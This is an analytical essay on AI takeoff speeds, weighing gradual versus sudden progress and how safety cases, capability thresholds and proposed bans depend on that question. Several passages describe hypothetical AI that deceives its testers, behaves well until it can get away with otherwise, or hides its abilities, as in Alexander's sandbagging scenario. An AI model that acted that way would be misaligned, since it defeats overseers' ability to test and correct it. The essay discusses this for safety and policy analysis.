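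In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set a default for the effects of AI rather than its abilities. They say we should expect AI to change society as other normal technologies have, with people and institutions deciding how fast they take it up. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

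A review in the law journal Jotwell explains the three stages in their account. Invention is creating a better language model, innovation is turning the model into a useful tool, such as one for legal research, and diffusion is getting law firms to adopt it. On this account, most of what generative AI had achieved was invention. Similarly, Narayanan says in a set of slides that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it will be useful.

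Gradual change could still be the default even after a large jump in AI's ability. Suppose an AI that can do all of a law firm's research appears overnight, and a tenth of firms adopt it each year. Its use would grow steadily for a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is no threshold of capability at which AI will suddenly transform the world. Anyone who predicts a sudden transformation has to explain how AI would get past the slow stages.

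The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. AI's effects may also be gradual only at first. The law firm example depends on customers who take ten years to decide. A laboratory that builds an AI able to do research can use it to develop the next AI without waiting for anyone else, and an AI that acted against its makers would not need customers. Slow adoption is therefore strong evidence about the economy as a whole but much weaker evidence about what happens inside a few companies.

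Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". If they are right, forecasters don't need to allow for an AI that could overpower everyone. But this is a claim about intelligence, and the history of electricity can't support it.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, stresses how badly people predict the social effects of technology. The popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did some of the harm from chatbots that flatter their users. Many had expected AI to manipulate elections very soon, which had not happened. The guide treats such surprises as typical of powerful technologies, including cars and social media. So even if AI is normal and spreads gradually, people may not predict its effects.

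### Can a new kind of AI start from nowhere?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, defended the prediction of an abrupt takeoff in his 2025 essay "Foom & Doom". He doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence and expects a new paradigm, a different basic method for building AI, to arrive abruptly. His main evidence that such a method exists is the human brain. On this view, the smooth progress of language models is a poor guide to takeoff, because superintelligence will come from a different method.

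One commenter replied that computing power and the general pattern of technology both favour continuity. The argument from technology is Christiano's, that new methods usually start out worse than old ones and take years to catch up. Whether computing power favours continuity depends on how much the new method needs. If the first system that can do a researcher's job needs a whole data centre, its builders must find more chips or better algorithms before they can run a second one, but if it needs a single chip, a company with 100,000 chips could run 100,000 copies on the first day.

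Nobody can measure how much computing power the method would need until it exists, so each side relies on a comparison. Byrnes can cite the brain, which does science without a data centre, while his critics can cite the history of machine learning, in which new methods have usually needed a lot of computing power before they were useful. The critics have more examples, but these involve AI much less capable than a brain.

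The success of language models does count against Byrnes in one way, because the better they become, the more a new method has to do to break any trend. If language models were already doing most AI research when the new method appeared, it would have to beat them, and they might well have helped to find it.

Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) complained that it assumes a discontinuity, but its main argument requires only a threshold. At some point, there will be a first AI that could kill everyone if it tried. People will have developed their safety methods on weaker systems, and those methods will have to work the first time they are used on one that strong. This is true even if AI abilities grow smoothly.

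The threshold alone is not enough, because there may be warning signs well before it. If engineers load a bridge one kilogram at a time, one particular kilogram will bring it down, but they can measure how far it sags long before that. Smooth progress is useful if people can learn from weaker AI systems what stronger ones will do, but much less useful if a system behaves well until it is strong enough to get away with behaving differently. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't need to assume a jump in ability, but without one they have to show that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over, just as reviewers who find gradual progress reassuring have to show that they will.

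### What does each default compare AI with?

Most of these disagreements about the burden of proof come from the choice of comparison:

| AI compared with | Who uses it | Default it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in general | Christiano, AI Impacts, Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual progress or gradual adoption | Few technologies could improve or use themselves |
| Past AI research | Karnofsky, Byrnes's critics | A moderate chance of AGI within decades, by way of visible steps | People did nearly all of that research |
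| Economic growth | Karnofsky, and Hanson in his work on growth modes | Steady growth over two centuries, acceleration over ten thousand years | The answer changes with the period |
| Intelligence in nature | Chalmers, Yudkowsky, Byrnes | Human-level AI is possible, and perhaps a small change in design can have a huge effect | Only one species has done it |

Thorstad draws on two of these, technology in general (drugs, crops and computer chips) and past AI (ratings). Chalmers uses nature for a more limited purpose than Yudkowsky does. He argues that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence without foresight, people should be able to as well. This supports his first step but isn't evidence of how sudden the later ones will be.

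Many of the defaults are compatible because they answer different questions. A forecaster could follow Chalmers on whether superintelligence is possible, Karnofsky on when transformative AI might come, Christiano on what happens just before it, and Narayanan and Kapoor on how quickly ordinary firms will use it. She would contradict herself only if she also accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superintelligence.

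For the narrower question of whether AI's abilities will jump, only the comparisons with technology, past AI and natural intelligence are of much use. The many cases from technology and past AI mostly favour gradual progress. The single case from nature, human intelligence, may favour a jump and is the only one that involves general intelligence. A forecaster who relies on technology and past AI must explain why AGI would follow the same pattern, and one who relies on the human case must explain why AGI would develop as human intelligence did.

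## Does the burden shift when the question is how to prepare?

The burdens of proof described so far concern what to believe. The case for an action depends on how much is at stake as well as on which outcome is more likely. A forecaster who finds the evidence for a jump too weak should go on thinking that gradual progress is more likely, but people may also have reason to prepare for a jump. A homeowner can sensibly buy fire insurance without showing that the house will probably burn down.

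Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a discontinuity in AI, which would cause a loss of 10 units, and that a precaution that requires giving up 1 unit would prevent the whole loss. The expected benefit is 20 per cent of 10, or 2 units, so the precaution is worth taking. It would not be worth taking if it required giving up 3 units. Someone can take the precaution and still accept that gradual progress is four times as likely as a discontinuity.

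In general, a fully effective precaution is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is greater than the cost divided by the loss. The dispute about starting probabilities therefore still matters, but mainly for expensive precautions:

| Probability of a jump | How large the loss must be to justify the precaution |
|---|---|
| 33% | More than 3 times the cost |
| 20% | More than 5 times the cost |
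| 5% | More than 20 times the cost |
| 1% | More than 100 times the cost |

The first row is roughly Christiano's estimate for a fast takeoff, although that is not quite the same as a discontinuity. The 5 per cent figure is Shah's starting point. Christiano could therefore support many of the precautions that Yudkowsky wants while thinking he is wrong about what will probably happen.

### What would each side prepare?

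As Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a gradual takeoff would make it obvious that AI was transforming the world before the situation became desperate. Researchers could test systems slightly below human level, find which safety methods failed and fix them. Governments would have time to react, but no single developer would control the outcome, so much of the useful work would be steering public and corporate policy.

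In a sudden takeoff, most people might still think transformative AI was thirty years away when it arrived. Researchers would have had to develop safety methods without trial and error, and those methods would have to work on a system unlike any the researchers had tested. The one advantage is that a single careful developer could do everything right without first persuading a government.

People can prepare for both gradual progress and a jump. Suppose the first team to prepare for either case would avert a loss of 8 units if that case arose, the second team 4, the third 2 and the fourth 1. If gradual progress has an 80 per cent chance and a jump 20 per cent, the first three teams preparing for gradual progress would avert expected losses of 6.4, 3.2 and 1.6, and a fourth would avert 0.8. The first team preparing for a jump would avert 1.6. Of four teams, three should therefore prepare for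 gradual progress and one for a jump, even though a jump is much less likely.

Gradual progress might also leave less time than the word "gradual" suggests. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano warns that such a takeoff could last only a few years, and that the world would be changing so fast that people could easily fail unless they had already prepared. If a new inspection agency takes five years to set up, a three-year takeoff will be over before the agency opens, even if the first warning comes on the first day.

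OpenAI has long planned around gradual progress. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it said that a gradual transition was better than a sudden one, and that releasing weaker systems would help avoid having only "one shot to get it right". An episode from 2026 shows how this is meant to work. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw it fail in new ways. The company paused access, used the failures to design new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. Its existing tests had missed these failures, which was tolerable because the model was not dangerous enough for its first mistakes to be irreversible.

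### Do safety methods carry over on a smooth curve?

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit distinguishes a sudden jump in capability from a continuous rise that only looks like a jump from a distance. If the rise is continuous, there are always intermediate systems, such as an AI that tries to deceive people but is bad at it. Developers who kept testing a model for deception during training would have a chance to notice, stop and experiment, because its ability to deceive wouldn't go from hopeless to undetectable in a single training step. They might also learn to control a system about as capable as themselves, then use it to help control the next one.

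Whether the people testing a model notice its progress in time depends on how often they test it. If its ability doubles every three months and they test it every three months, the model is twice as able at each test as at the one before. If its ability doubles every week, the growth is just as smooth, but thirteen doublings fit between tests, and the model is about 8,000 times as able at the next one.

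One commenter on Kulveit's essay imagined a new algorithm that took a model from nothing to the level of a small child in a day, and to superintelligence the day after. Kulveit replied that developers could still stop at around human level if they were watching closely, perhaps because an earlier, smaller disaster had taught them to. The commenter expected the transition to take a year or two but thought the extra time would hardly help, because the safety problems would be hard and competition would rule out a pause. The two disagree more about how institutions would respond than about how fast AI would advance.

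The system may also hide its progress. Alexander describes an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to pretend to be weaker for a year. Its ability grows smoothly during that year, but the people testing it see a plateau and then a catastrophe.

Even honest test results may not predict how an AI will behave after release, when it can do things it couldn't do in an isolated test environment. This matters little if the AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe in either setting. But a slightly stronger successor might be able to cause one only after release, so its good behaviour in the test would be weak evidence of how it would behave then.

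Kulveit agrees that "continuity does not imply safety". He adds that gradual progress could make some problems harder, because people might align each human-level system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world full of them. Researchers could test whether safety methods carry over by settling on a method with one generation of models and applying it unchanged to the next few.

Developers already rely on such methods carrying over to larger training runs. OpenAI, for example, put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding a model for good results) while it used smaller runs to study model behaviour and check its safeguards. The smaller runs are useful only if the largest one produces broadly similar behaviour.

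### Who has to make the case in practice?

Policymakers cannot wait for forecasters to agree. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review written for governments, leaves open both a plateau and a rapid acceleration in AI progress. Despite this uncertainty, several groups have proposed who should have to prove what before AI development continues.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) is the strictest proposal. Its more than 71,000 signatories call for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports it. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement makes no claim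 about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive, so a gradualist can sign it. It requires developers to convince most of the scientific community that superintelligence would be safe, rather than requiring critics to prove that it would be dangerous.

Another approach is to write safety cases for AI, as companies do in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of argument that a safety case for AI could contain, including that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe.

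In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. This weakens any argument that a new model will be safe because the last one was.

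The proposal also moves the burden to an earlier stage. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that older safety frameworks had focused mainly on releasing finished models. A check before release comes too late if a model can do serious harm during training. But a check before or during training requires predicting what the model will be able to do by the end. If a developer argues in its safety case that the model won't be able to break into a power grid because the last one was nowhere near able to, it is assuming that progress is gradual, which is the claim in dispute.

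卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that under OpenAI's guidelines someone from another team should write a dissenting report on each safety case. Any senior reviewer can veto the training run. Suppose three reviewers each object to 80 per cent of dangerous runs and 10 per cent of safe ones. If they judge independently, they will stop over 99 per cent of the dangerous runs and 27 per cent of the safe ones. Colleagues who share an employer and read the same documents will not be independent, so the real protection would be weaker.

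On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* extended the idea to the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people could still monitor the models. OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and partly by other tests.

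Perplexity is a risky choice if the worry is a jump, because it can fall smoothly while abilities change abruptly, as GPT-3's arithmetic did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Such reasoning produced the sharpest rise in Epoch AI's index in 2024. A limit based on perplexity alone could have missed one of the largest recent changes in what AI can do, so the other tests are essential.

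Anthropic chose a simpler limit the same day. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The wait would lengthen a six-month development cycle by about 8 per cent and double a two-week one. The rule therefore slows development only slightly if progress stays slow, and has a larger effect if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

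These are still largely promises by the companies that have to keep them. In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its models, code and training data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but says it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI can also ask at least one assessor to leave confidential evidence out of its reports, although that assessor may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. Experts told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), that the companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own oversight. President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax and sees no need for new rules, which leaves the burden on those who would restrict AI.

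### Can a small probability justify any restriction?

Even a tiny probability seems to justify an expensive precaution if the possible loss is large enough. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives. By that standard, governments could forbid much ordinary research, since nobody can prove that its chance of causing a catastrophe is lower than one in a million.

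But restrictions have small chances of terrible results too. A ban might delay a drug that would have stopped a pandemic, or leave the most powerful AI to a less careful government. If the ban also has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to everyone's death, the two expected losses cancel out. Nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities well enough to say which is larger, so a calculation that relies on them favours neither caution nor its opposite.

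The probabilities in the takeoff debate are much larger, and people can argue about them with evidence. But the chance of a jump differs from the chance that a precaution will prevent a disaster. Suppose a jump has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would lead to catastrophe one time in five, and the precaution would prevent half of those catastrophes. The precaution then has a 0.5 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, so the loss from a catastrophe must be more than 200 times the loss from taking the precaution, rather than the 20 times in the table. A two-week wait may easily pass this test. A prohibition that delayed medical advances for decades would need a far stronger case, though the loss of all human life might be great enough to justify it.

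Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under twenty years, but he thinks democratic governments are meant to react to events. In a debate with Max Tegmark about the proposed prohibition, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball stressed experimentation and the practical obstacles to a ban. Reacting works well if harm starts small and grows slowly enough for laws to catch up, but badly if the first serious harm is too severe to recover from. Ball's policy therefore depends on some confidence that there will be warnings.

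His emphasis on experiments also bears on how a prohibition could end. Scientists need evidence to reach a consensus that superintelligence would be safe, and they can't get it from the systems that the prohibition forbids. If progress is gradual and safety methods carry over to stronger systems, experiments on weaker AI could supply much of that evidence, and the prohibition might be fairly short. If a jump is likely, the same experiments would reveal much less about superintelligence, and scientists would need a theory good enough to predict how an untested system would behave.
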